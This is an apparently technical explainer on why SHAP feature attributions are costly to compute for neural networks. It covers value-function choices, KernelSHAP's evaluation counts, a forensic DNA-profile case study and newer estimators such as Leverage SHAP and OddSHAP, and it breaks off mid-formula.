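# Why SHAP is hard to apply to deep models: the cost of KernelSHAP, the limits of DeepSHAP, and the problem of embeddings

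## What a Shapley value is and why networks make it expensive

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. It assigns a number to each feature of the input, such as a column of a table, a pixel or a word. A positive number means that the feature raised the prediction, and a negative number means that it lowered it. Together, the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. They are based on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing what a group earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods shared one additive form, and argued that Shapley values were the right numbers to use in it. Their paper had more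 than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar by October 2025, according to van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*.

Feature attribution is simple for a linear model. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so each product is that feature's contribution. However, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the product measures the feature against a value of zero, which may be a strange baseline for something like a person's height. Attribution is harder for neural networks because their features interact. The effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others, so no single coefficient describes it.

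### Averaging over orderings

Shapley solved this by looking at every group a member could join. In SHAP, the members, or players, are the features. A *coalition* is a subset of the features that we treat as present while treating the rest as absent, and a *value function* v gives the model's output for each coalition. The *explicand* is the input whose prediction we want to explain.

Lundberg and Lee give a small example in which a sickness score is 5 when a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 with neither. To explain the score of a patient with both symptoms, we add the symptoms one at a time. If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then changes it by −3. If cough comes first, the two contributions swap. Each symptom's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orderings, (5 − 3)/2 = 1. The two values sum to 2,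 the patient's score.

With n features there are n! orderings. Write N for the set of all features and P for the set of features that come before feature i in an ordering π. The Shapley value of i is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P)\big].$$

Many orderings put the same features ahead of i, and each of those gives the same difference. Grouping them turns the average over orderings into a weighted sum over subsets:

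$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The weight comes from counting the orders in which features can be added. The members of S can come before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining features can follow it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

With two features, both weights are one half. A second puzzle from Lundberg and Lee has three players, so coalitions of size zero, one and two have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. Three men win as many dollars as the best quiz score among them, and their scores are 5, 4 and 0. The first man adds 5 if he arrives before the second man and 1 if he arrives after him, which is 3 on average, so his share is 3. The second man adds 4 or nothing, for a share of 2, and the third man gets 0. Lundberg and Lee gave the sickness score puzzle to 30 people and the quiz puzzle to 52, and report that the most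 common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two earlier methods, LIME and DeepLIFT. This is encouraging, but the puzzles were small enough to solve in one's head, and networks are not.

### What the uniqueness theorem covers

The main argument for Shapley values is the properties they satisfy. *Additivity*, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and game theorists call efficiency, means that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the value of the empty coalition. When absent features take their values from a set of reference rows, the value of the empty coalition is the average prediction on those rows. *Missingness* means that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is at least as high.

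Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only the Shapley values have all three properties is wrong as stated, but easy to repair. It needs a fourth condition, *symmetry*, which requires that two features that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee (2016) listed symmetry among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but dropped it as redundant a year later. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that uses one ordering for everything. On the sickness score, a rule that always adds fever first would assign 5 to fever and −3 to cough. The sum is still 2, and the rule is consistent, but it treats two interchangeable symptoms differently. Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in the 2017 proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if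 symmetry is already assumed. With symmetry restored, and with corrected weights for inputs where some features are missing from the start, van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are unique.

The corrected theorem still applies only to exact Shapley values. A method that approximates them, or uses them in some of its steps, need not have the same properties. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product of three features, all equal to 1 in the explicand and 0 in the reference input. By symmetry, each feature should get 1/3. But a method that applies Shapley values step by step gives a different result if the model multiplies the first two features and then multiplies their product by the third. The method splits the credit in half at the last multiplication and splits one of those halves again at the first, so the features get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the model multiplies a different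 pair first, another feature gets the 1/2, even though the function is the same.

Those shares add up to 1, as they should, but a correct sum is weak evidence that an attribution is right. Chen and colleagues describe a standard correction that spreads any shortfall evenly over the features, so even a poor estimate will sum correctly once it is applied.

### Filling in absent features

The theorem also takes the value function as given, but for a neural network someone has to choose it. The sickness score has a natural meaning for "no cough", whereas a network that expects 784 pixel values can't leave any out, because its first layer needs a number in every position. One could train a separate network for every subset of features, as some early work did with regression models, but this would take far too much computation, and the result would describe many different models. Practitioners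 usually keep the original network and fill in values for the missing features. The SHAP library's documentation describes this as simulating a missing feature by giving it the values it takes in a set of reference data.

There are three common ways of doing so, and they can give different attributions for the same prediction.

The *baseline* value function uses a single reference input, the baseline. Present features keep the explicand's values and absent ones take the baseline's, so each coalition requires one *model evaluation*, meaning one forward pass on one row. Choosing the baseline is difficult because the attributions depend on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a gender column and an all-zeros baseline. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the column codes male as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model that codes male as 1. Similarly, in an image,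 a pixel that already matches the baseline can never receive credit. Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's age, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

The *marginal* value function, sometimes called interventional, replaces the single baseline with a *background set* of many baselines, one per row, and averages the model's output over them. Its Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values computed for each row. ModelOriented's documentation for an R implementation gives 50 to 500 rows as typical, though it allows a single "off" row for data such as handwritten digits. Averaging makes the choice of any one row matter less, but it multiplies the number of model evaluations by the size of the set. It also still feeds the network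 mixtures of two inputs, whose features may never occur together.

The *conditional* value function, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], avoids those mixtures by averaging only over values of the absent features that are plausible given the present ones. It is the expected output for inputs that agree with the explicand on the coalition S. This expectation is hard to estimate from data. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet, which may match nobody in the data except the person whose prediction we are explaining. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other row shares any of the explicand's values, every feature receives the same attribution whatever the model does. Smoothing helps, but we then have to choose how much to smooth.

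The answers can differ widely even for a model that returns the first of its two features and ignores the second. Suppose the two features are always equal in the data, both 0 in half the rows and both 1 in the other half, and the input being explained is (1, 1).

| Value function | Output with no features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
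| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every row of the table contains exact Shapley values. The conditional version credits a feature that the model never uses, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. This also happens on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and those seven still had nonzero conditional values. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through its correlates may want this behaviour, while someone debugging the model probably wants to know which inputs it uses. For that reason, Chen and colleagues accept both the marginal and the conditional version. They also advise against relying on a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version and prove a uniqueness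 result for it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version and then offered two simplifications to make them computable:

$$E[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}]).$$

Here S̄ is the set of absent features. The first step assumes *feature independence*, meaning that the present features carry no information about the absent ones, and replaces the conditional value function with the marginal one. The second step assumes *model linearity*. A linear model's average output equals its output at the average input, so a single baseline of feature means can replace the whole background set.

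Both assumptions are doubtful for a network. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and networks are useful largely because they are not linear. The second step fails even for the product of two features. Its average output over the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.5, but its output at the average row (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25.

### Counting coalitions

Even after we choose a value function, the subset formula sums over every coalition, and n features have 2ⁿ of them. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, so with a background set of 100 rows, an exact answer for one prediction takes 102,400 model evaluations, which is manageable. Twenty features have about a million coalitions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact evaluation as generally infeasible beyond that point. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features and about 10²³⁶ coalitions,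 too many to evaluate on any hardware.

Using coarser features reduces the number of coalitions. In van Batenburg's example, cutting a 256-by-256 image into four blocks leaves only 16 coalitions, but the explanation can then assign importance only to whole quarters of the image.

For tree models, one can compute a Shapley value for every feature without evaluating every coalition. A decision tree sends each input along a path of tests, one feature per test, to a leaf that holds the prediction. Whether an input reaches a particular leaf depends only on the features along that leaf's path. A tree of depth six tests at most six features on the way to any leaf, so at most 64 coalitions matter there, even if the table has 500 columns. Because Shapley values are additive across models, one can compute them separately for each leaf and add them up, first over the leaves and then over all the trees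 in an ensemble. Interventional TreeSHAP does this and, as Chen and colleagues explain, computes exact marginal Shapley values in time proportional to the size of the tree and the number of baselines.

An ordinary network has nothing like the short path. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function, and the next layer mixes those results again. The effect of one pixel can then depend on all 783 others at once, so the calculation can't be split into small pieces and solved separately. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a faster method has to use some special structure in the model or settle for an approximation. A 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues found that the fast methods for standard deep networks were all biased, even for marginal values, which are easier to estimate.

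Researchers have taken three approaches to the problem. KernelSHAP and its successors treat the network as a black box, run it on a sample of coalitions, and estimate the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. DeepSHAP passes approximate attributions backwards through the network's layers, which takes about as much computation as running the model on each baseline. The third approach moves the computation to training, either by teaching a second network to produce the attributions or by restricting the original network's design so that its Shapley values are easy to compute.

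*Multi-input networks*, which are common in modern systems, complicate Shapley value calculations. These networks take two or more separate inputs, often of different types, and combine them internally. A medical model, for example, might combine a scan with a row of blood measurements. A coalition can include features from both, so an explanation method has to handle the inputs together.

An *embedding* is a learned vector of real numbers that represents an object such as a word, a category or an image. Networks calculate with these vectors, but a single coordinate usually means nothing to a reader. For word embeddings, Lundberg and Lee suggested in 2016 that the feature should be the presence or absence of the whole word. That still leaves the choice of vector for an absent word open.

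## KernelSHAP and the number of model evaluations it needs

KernelSHAP treats the network as a black box, so the same code can explain a convolutional network, a transformer or several models chained together. It needs no gradients, so it still works if a step in the model, such as rounding, has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues note that Shapley explanations, unlike gradient-based methods, can accommodate discrete features.

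Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that KernelSHAP's estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the number of sampled coalitions grows, if the value function is bounded. Sampling more coalitions therefore reduces the estimation error toward zero, but it doesn't correct faults in the value function the user chose. Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, relied on this convergence when they tested ViaSHAP, a network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions. They used a close variant of KernelSHAP, run until it converged, as the ground truth.

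The difficulty is how many model evaluations convergence takes.

### Turning coalitions into a regression

KernelSHAP grew out of LIME, which switches parts of an input on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. LIME weights the altered inputs by a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. While preparing their paper, they found that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

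The algorithm first draws a random coalition and writes it as a vector z of n zeros and ones, with a one for each present feature. For a digit image, z has 784 entries. The algorithm then fills in the absent pixels from each row of the background set. With 100 background rows, this produces 100 hybrid images, and the network's average output on them is v(z), the value of the coalition. The algorithm repeats this for m coalitions.

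The *Shapley kernel* determines how much each coalition S counts in the regression:

$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

With four features, coalitions of one, two and three features have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Very small and very large coalitions count most because they show what a feature does almost alone, or what happens when it is missing from an almost complete input. As Covert and Lee describe KernelSHAP, one can draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to μ and count each draw equally, instead of weighting the coalitions afterwards. For the digit image, a draw is about 196 times as likely to contain exactly one pixel as exactly 392.

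The kernel's formula divides by zero for the empty and the full coalition, so their weights are infinite. With an infinite weight, even a tiny error at that coalition would make the total error infinite, so the fitted model has to match both values exactly. In practice the algorithm evaluates both coalitions once and turns them into constraints. The empty coalition fixes the intercept at v(∅), and the full coalition fixes the sum of the attributions. What remains is a least-squares problem with one constraint:

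$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(v(\varnothing)+z_j^{\top}\phi-v(z_j)\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

It has a direct solution. Let Â be the average of zzᵀ over the sampled coalitions, and let b̂ be the average of z(v(z) − v(∅)). Then

$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

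The term Â⁻¹b̂ is the ordinary least-squares answer, and the fraction corrects it so that the attributions have the required sum.

In the quiz puzzle from the previous section, the three men's scores are 5, 4 and 0, and a group wins its best score. With three players, the kernel gives all six partial coalitions the same weight, and a fit to all six returns the exact Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0. Suppose instead that the sample contained only the three men on their own. Their winnings of 5, 4 and 0 add up to 9, but the constraint requires a total of 5, so the regression takes 4/3 off each man and returns 3.67, 2.67 and −1.33. The third man never changes the outcome, yet he gets a large negative share. A sample of only the three pairs gives 2.33, 1.33 and 1.33, which is wrong by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Some later estimators exploit this by sampling each coalition together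 with its complement. Both wrong answers add up to 5, because the constraint guarantees the sum however poor the sample is.

KernelSHAP uses each coalition to estimate every feature's attribution at once, whereas the older Shapley sampling method draws separate samples for each feature. Lundberg and Lee compared the two on a decision tree that used all 10 of its features and another that used 3 of 100, repeating the estimates 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP gave more accurate estimates with fewer model evaluations, especially with an added penalty that favours explanations with few nonzero attributions.

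### Counting the forward passes

Each coalition takes one forward pass per background row. The hybrids also contain the explicand's own values, so a new explicand means starting again. With m coalitions, B background rows and E explicands, the cost is therefore

$$\text{model evaluations}\approx m\times B\times E.$$

In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits. If each sampled coalition is averaged over 100 background rows, one explanation takes 5 million forward passes. On hardware that processes 10,000 digit images a second, one explanation would take a little over eight minutes, and a thousand would take nearly six days. The passes are independent, so more hardware can shorten the wait but not reduce their number. Each pass returns scores for all ten digits, so explaining every class takes ten regressions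 but no extra passes.

Sampling fewer coalitions reduces the number of passes. Covert and Lee used 2,048 coalitions per run to compare estimators on tables with up to 100 features. Using 2,048 coalitions on the digit image, again with 100 background rows, would take 204,800 passes. But the regression has 784 unknowns, one per pixel, so 2,048 coalitions would provide fewer than three equations per unknown, compared with about 64 in the 2017 experiment.

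KernelSHAP also needs at least as many coalitions as features, because with fewer, Â has no inverse and the formula above fails. The SHAP library lets users add a penalty to the regression, which can produce an answer from a smaller sample. The usual penalty pushes small attributions to zero, so it relies on the assumption that only a few features matter. That may be reasonable for a table with many irrelevant columns, but it is less convincing for an image in which hundreds of pixels each contribute a little.

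The regression also takes time. Inverting an n-by-n matrix takes roughly n³ steps. For 784 pixels that is about half a billion steps, which is far less computation than 5 million forward passes. But a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its matrix would have more than 22 billion entries, and the regression would be impractical even if the network ran instantly.

### How many coalitions are enough

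KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random, so two runs on the same prediction give different attributions. With a small sample, the attributions can differ enough to change the ranking of the features or turn a positive attribution negative.

The variance of this error is proportional to 1/m, so the standard error is proportional to 1/√m. Halving the standard error takes four times as many coalitions, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For the digit image, halving it by going from 50,000 coalitions to 200,000 would raise the number of passes per explanation from 5 million to 20 million.

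Covert and Lee proved this rate only for a modified version of KernelSHAP, which computes the matrix A exactly instead of estimating it from the sample. That version is also provably unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average at any sample size. The original is harder to analyse because Â and b̂ come from the same random draws and the solution multiplies b̂ by the inverse of Â, so they tested it experimentally. On census, bank-marketing and credit data, the variance multiplied by the number of samples m stayed roughly constant, as it would at a 1/m rate. They also ran both versions 250 times on one census prediction and found that nearly all the error was variance, which a larger sample reduces, rather than bias. None of the models in these experiments was a neural network, but the proof for the modified version doesn't depend on the type of model.

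They then used the rate to decide when to stop. Let σ̂ᵢ be the estimated standard error of feature i's attribution. Sampling stops when

$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\big(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\big),$$

where t is a tolerance such as 0.01. At that setting, the largest standard error is less than 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. To estimate the standard errors for the original KernelSHAP, the procedure splits the sample into small batches, fits a regression to each batch, and measures how much the answers vary. It then scales that variance down to the full sample size, assuming the 1/m rate.

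The same assumption gives a forecast of the total number of coalitions needed, which one can write as

$$\hat m_{\text{total}} = m\left(\frac{\max_i\hat\sigma_i}{t\,(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i)}\right)^{2}.$$

Suppose that after 1,000 coalitions the largest standard error is 3% of the gap. Cutting it to 1%, a threefold reduction, takes nine times as many coalitions, or 9,000. In Covert and Lee's tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as sampling went on. A user can therefore run a short trial to estimate whether a full explanation will take minutes or days.

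Small attributions can remain imprecise relative to their size even when a run satisfies the rule. With t = 0.01, a 95% confidence interval can extend about 2% of the gap on either side of an estimate, so the sign of a very small attribution may still be uncertain. In an image, this could affect many pixels. The rule also measures only the error from sampling coalitions, so a run can converge even if the background rows are a poor choice for the comparison.

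### Measured running times

Alkhatib and colleagues timed KernelSHAP on six tabular datasets, using an Nvidia V100 GPU and 16 processor cores. The table gives the time for 1,000 explanations.

| Dataset | Features | Seconds for 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14 | 56.92 |
| House 16H | 16 | 53.12 |
| Elevators | 18 | 54.22 |
| Microaggregation 2 | 20 | 79.97 |
| First-order theorem proving | 51 | 436.25 |
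| Indian Pines | 220 | 43,124.66 |

The explanations for Adult took less than a minute, and those for Indian Pines took almost 12 hours. Indian Pines has about 16 times as many features as Adult, but its explanations took 758 times as long.

A slower network is unlikely to explain the difference in running time. If KernelSHAP was explaining the same networks as in the rest of the paper, each could process 1,000 rows in under three milliseconds on either dataset. Alkhatib and colleagues don't report how many coalitions or background rows they used for the timings, so it is hard to be sure of the cause. One likely cause is that the wider table needed more coalitions, especially if they ran the timed explanations to convergence, as they did for their ground truth.

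The matrix arithmetic may also have contributed to the running time. Covert and Lee's pseudocode for the unbiased version updates the attributions and their standard errors after every draw, which involves multiplying n-by-n matrices and takes time that grows roughly as n³. From the theorem-proving data to Indian Pines, n³ grows 80-fold, and the running time grew 99-fold. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it suggests that evaluating the network may not have taken most of the time.

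These timings are therefore better evidence of how the number of features affects running time than of how long it would take to explain a large network, because the networks here were tiny. A large image or language model would take far longer on every forward pass, and its inputs would usually have more than 220 features.

### Fewer rows and larger features

The cost formula suggests some obvious savings. Most of them change the question that the explanation answers, as well as its price.

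The easiest way to reduce the number of forward passes is to use fewer background rows. Going from 100 rows to 10 cuts it by a factor of ten. But the attributions now explain why the prediction differs from the average prediction over those ten rows, and a different ten could give different attributions. Marginal Shapley values are averages over the background rows, so with a tenth as many randomly chosen rows, the standard error from the choice of rows is about 3.2 times as large. Sampling more coalitions can't reduce this error, and Covert and Lee's stopping rule doesn't detect it. When the number of passes is fixed, it makes little sense to estimate each coalition's contribution very precisely against a handful of arbitrary rows.

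Grouping features can save many more passes. For images, the usual groups are *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels that are present or absent together. LIME uses them and replaces an absent patch with the average of the pixels around it. Cutting the 28-by-28 digit image into 16 square blocks leaves 65,536 coalitions. Evaluating all of them against 100 background rows takes about 6.6 million passes, slightly more than the 50,000-coalition estimate for single pixels, but gives exact values for the blocks. With eight blocks, an exact answer takes only 25,600 passes.

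Grouping pixels into blocks lowers the resolution of the attributions, as with the quartered image in the previous section. If some pixels in a block raise the score and others lower it by the same amount, their effects can also cancel out, leaving the block with an attribution near zero even though the network depends heavily on those pixels.

Grouping can also change the credit of features outside the group. In the three-feature product from the previous section, each feature gets 1/3 without grouping. If we group the first two, the group and the third feature become two players that are both needed for the output, so each gets 1/2. The third feature's attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although neither it nor the model has changed, and the group gets less than the 2/3 its members had between them. A group's attribution measures what the group contributes when its members are always present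 or absent together, so it does not, in general, equal the sum of their individual attributions.

That may be the better question when the members of a group mean little on their own, as with single pixels or the coordinates of an embedding. The groups should match a division the reader cares about, and the explanation should list them, because different groups could give different results.

For a long time series, an analyst can also compute attributions only for the values in a window around the point of interest. This doesn't change those attributions if the prediction can't depend on anything outside the window, because the values outside would have had attributions of zero. Otherwise, the analyst is assuming that the outside values can be ignored, since the explanation holds them at their actual values and assigns them no attribution, however much they affect the prediction.

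### Explaining a DNA-profile classifier

Elborough, Taylor and Humphries (2024), in *A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data*, combined windows with grouping to explain a network used in forensic work. A forensic laboratory turns a DNA sample into a set of traces whose peaks mark DNA fragments. The system here uses six dyes, so each profile has six lanes of 5,200 scan points, or 31,200 values. A reader has to separate the real DNA signals, called alleles, from several kinds of artefact. One is *pull-up*, a small false peak that appears when a strong signal in one lane leaks into another at the same position.

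At Forensic Science SA, an Australian laboratory, two people used to read each profile independently. In 2021 the laboratory replaced one of them with a convolutional network. An expert may have to defend the network's decisions in court, and so may need to say which parts of a profile led to a particular classification.

The network classifies each scan point from a window of 201 positions across the six lanes, which reduces the relevant input from 31,200 values to 1,206. That is still far too many for an exact calculation, so Elborough and colleagues narrowed the search in three rounds. In the first round, the six lanes are the features, and the program evaluates all 64 coalitions, replacing absent lanes with zeros. It keeps the two lanes whose attributions are furthest from zero and splits each into three sections. These six sections are the features in the second round, which evaluates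 another 64 coalitions. The program then splits each of the two most influential sections into three for the third round. The final blocks are about 23 scan points long, roughly the width of one peak.

For each category, this takes 192 coalitions. There is no sampling error, because every round covers all of its coalitions, and each coalition needs only one model evaluation, because absent features are filled with zeros. On a laptop with a powerful graphics card, explaining one scan point for all six categories took about a second. Following the top three blocks instead of two took 3 seconds, and following the top four took 22, because splitting four blocks into three parts each gives 12 features and therefore 4,096 coalitions per round. Elborough and colleagues estimate that a whole profile would take less than an hour, but at one second each, 5,200 positions would take 87 minutes, even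 if one calculation covered all six lanes at a position. This discrepancy matters little in practice, since an analyst would normally question only a few peaks.

The results look sensible. In one example, the network classified a small peak in the fourth lane as pull-up. The block at the same position in the sixth lane got an attribution of 0.94, while the block containing the peak got −0.03. A human expert would also look for a strong signal at the same position in another lane to recognise pull-up. Elborough and colleagues found similar patterns when they combined explanations from 19 complete profiles.

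Agreement with experts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the numbers are accurate Shapley values for the whole window, because each round divides up a different change in output. When the program drops a lane after the first round, that lane keeps its original values from then on and gets no further credit. The six final attributions should therefore add up to the change in output when the program blanks only the two sections under study. In the pull-up example, they add up to 0.92, the effect of blanking only one section in each of two lanes.

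Narrowing the search can also discard important regions. If a lane contains one region that supports a classification and another that opposes it equally, the lane may get a value near zero in the first round and drop out, so neither region would appear in the explanation. Flat runs of zeros in the input are also a concern, because the network normally sees some background noise and its training data contains nothing like them. Elborough and colleagues saw no significant harm from the zeros, but suggest trying realistic noise instead.

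Ordinary KernelSHAP could test whether the narrowing loses anything. At the final block size, the window contains 54 blocks, nine in each lane, which is too many to evaluate every coalition but few enough to sample. If absent blocks are again replaced with zeros, 2,048 coalitions would take 2,048 model evaluations, and the same evaluations would give SHAP values for all six categories. Covert and Lee's stopping rule would then show whether that sample was large enough.

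## Estimators that need fewer evaluations

Of the three factors in KernelSHAP's compute, m × B × E, a better estimator can reduce only the number of coalitions, m, without changing what the explanation means. Many researchers therefore regard reducing the compute as mainly a sampling problem. If a new method reached the same accuracy with a tenth of the coalitions, the digit explanation would take 500,000 forward passes instead of 5 million, and its attributions would still estimate the same Shapley values.

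Several estimators that save many evaluations have appeared since 2021. Much of the evidence for them comes from tree models, where TreeSHAP gives exact values for comparison. There are fewer tests on neural networks, and these use few features and show smaller gains.

### Sampling coalitions in pairs

In the quiz puzzle, the regression on the three single men and the regression on the three pairs had equal and opposite errors, so averaging their answers gives the exact Shapley values. Covert and Lee proposed *paired sampling*, which uses this cancellation by evaluating every sampled coalition S together with its complement S̄, the features that S leaves out.

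Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gave a general explanation of why pairing helps. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

If we swap the present and absent features, the odd part changes sign and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the subset formula, a coalition that contains feature i has a positive weight, and its complement, which lacks i, has a negative weight of the same size. Collecting the terms in pairs gives

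$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S)-v(\bar S)\big].$$

The sickness score shows how much of a value function can be irrelevant to the Shapley values. Fever alone and cough alone are complementary coalitions, and both score 5, so their difference is zero. If each scored 500 instead, each symptom's Shapley value would still be 1. But a regression fitted to only the fever coalition would give 5 to fever and −3 to cough, or 500 and −498 with the larger scores. Pairing cancels the even part within each pair, which would otherwise add noise that only a large sample averages out.

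A pair takes two evaluations, so pairing has to reduce the variance by more than two independent draws would. Covert and Lee proved that it does for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP if the terms that a coalition and its complement add to the regression tend to vary in opposite directions. For games that don't meet this condition, they proved a weaker result that covers each feature's term separately. Fumagalli and colleagues also warn that pairing has no general guarantee, because m evaluations give only m/2 independent equations, but pairing performed better on every dataset in their experiments.

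Covert and Lee report an average ninefold speed-up over the original KernelSHAP on four tabular datasets. A speed-up of that size would cut the time per explanation for the digit image from about eight minutes to under one. But their models were boosted trees and logistic regression, and the result may not carry over to deep networks. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, earlier work had proved that paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact Shapley values when features interact only in pairs. The remaining error therefore comes from interactions among three or more features, and deep networks may have many of those.

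### Drawing coalitions by leverage

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their weight in the regression. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) call this choice heuristic and replace it with leverage score sampling, a method from regression theory.

A *leverage score* measures how much a fit depends on one particular row of the data. Suppose we estimate two unknowns, x and y, from 100 equations, of which 99 mention only x and one mentions only y. The last equation has a leverage of 1, because nothing else determines y. If the other 99 are identical, each has a leverage of 1/99, and losing one would hardly matter. For a data matrix X with rows xⱼ, the score is

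$$\ell_j = x_j\,(X^{\top}X)^{+}x_j^{\top},$$

where the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse. Sampling rows in proportion to these scores makes it unlikely that the sample misses a row the fit depends on.

The full Shapley regression has a row for every coalition except the empty and the full one, so computing the leverage scores one by one would take as long as the exact calculation. Musco and Witter avoided this by proving that, once the regression takes account of the required sum, a coalition's leverage is proportional to one divided by the number of coalitions of its size. Every size therefore has the same total probability of being drawn. Their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, picks a size between 1 and n − 1 at random, picks a random coalition of that size, and reweights the regression to correct for this sampling. On the digit image, KernelSHAP is much more likely to draw very small and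 very large coalitions than those in between, whereas Leverage SHAP is as likely to draw a coalition of 392 pixels as a coalition of one.

The guarantee for Leverage SHAP concerns the regression's objective. Let R(φ) be the weighted squared error of attributions φ over all coalitions, with each coalition weighted by μ(S)/(n − 1). If φ are the exact Shapley values and φ̃ the estimates, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

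$$R(\tilde\phi)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,R(\phi),$$

and the algorithm needs on the order of n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) coalitions to achieve this. For a fixed accuracy, that number grows only slightly faster than the number of features. For 784 pixels, n log n is about 5,200, although the theorem leaves the constant in front of it open.

So the estimates are guaranteed to predict the coalitions' values almost as well as the exact Shapley values do, which is different from being close to the Shapley values. Musco and Witter also derive a bound on the attributions themselves. With the weights above, the inequality implies

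$$\sum_i(\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le \varepsilon\,n\,R(\phi).$$

R(φ) is zero if the features don't interact, and it grows as the value function departs from a simple sum. The same number of coalitions therefore gives a weaker guarantee on the attributions of a model with strong interactions. Musco and Witter note that estimating Shapley values with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general.

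In practice, Leverage SHAP's average error was roughly half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library, which already uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. The improvement was largest when few coalitions were sampled relative to the number of features, and when the coalition values were noisy, as they are when they come from only a few background rows. Both conditions are common when explaining a network.

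### Fitting a surrogate with interactions

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP both approximate the value function with one number per feature, so any interaction that pairing doesn't cancel adds error. A more flexible *surrogate*, a model that predicts a coalition's value from its zeros and ones, can learn some of these interactions from the same sample. The surrogate's Shapley values become the estimate, so they must be easy to compute.

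PolySHAP fits a polynomial, which can represent the sickness score exactly as 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × fever × cough. It divides each coefficient equally among the features in its term, so fever gets 5 − 4 = 1. But the polynomial can have too many terms. With 784 pixels, there are more than 80 million groups of three. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, with paired sampling, adding all the terms for groups of two leaves the attributions unchanged. The same is true whenever the largest group size goes from an odd number to the next even one.

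Regression MSR approximates the network with an ensemble of boosted trees and computes the ensemble's Shapley values with TreeSHAP. Because the trees are only an approximation, these values could remain wrong however many coalitions we evaluate. Regression MSR therefore estimates the Shapley values of the trees' errors, v(S) − v̂(S), and adds them to the TreeSHAP values. This is valid because Shapley values are additive, which is also why TreeSHAP can add up values across trees.

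OddSHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced, combines trees with a polynomial and spends nothing on the even part. Its terms have the form

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

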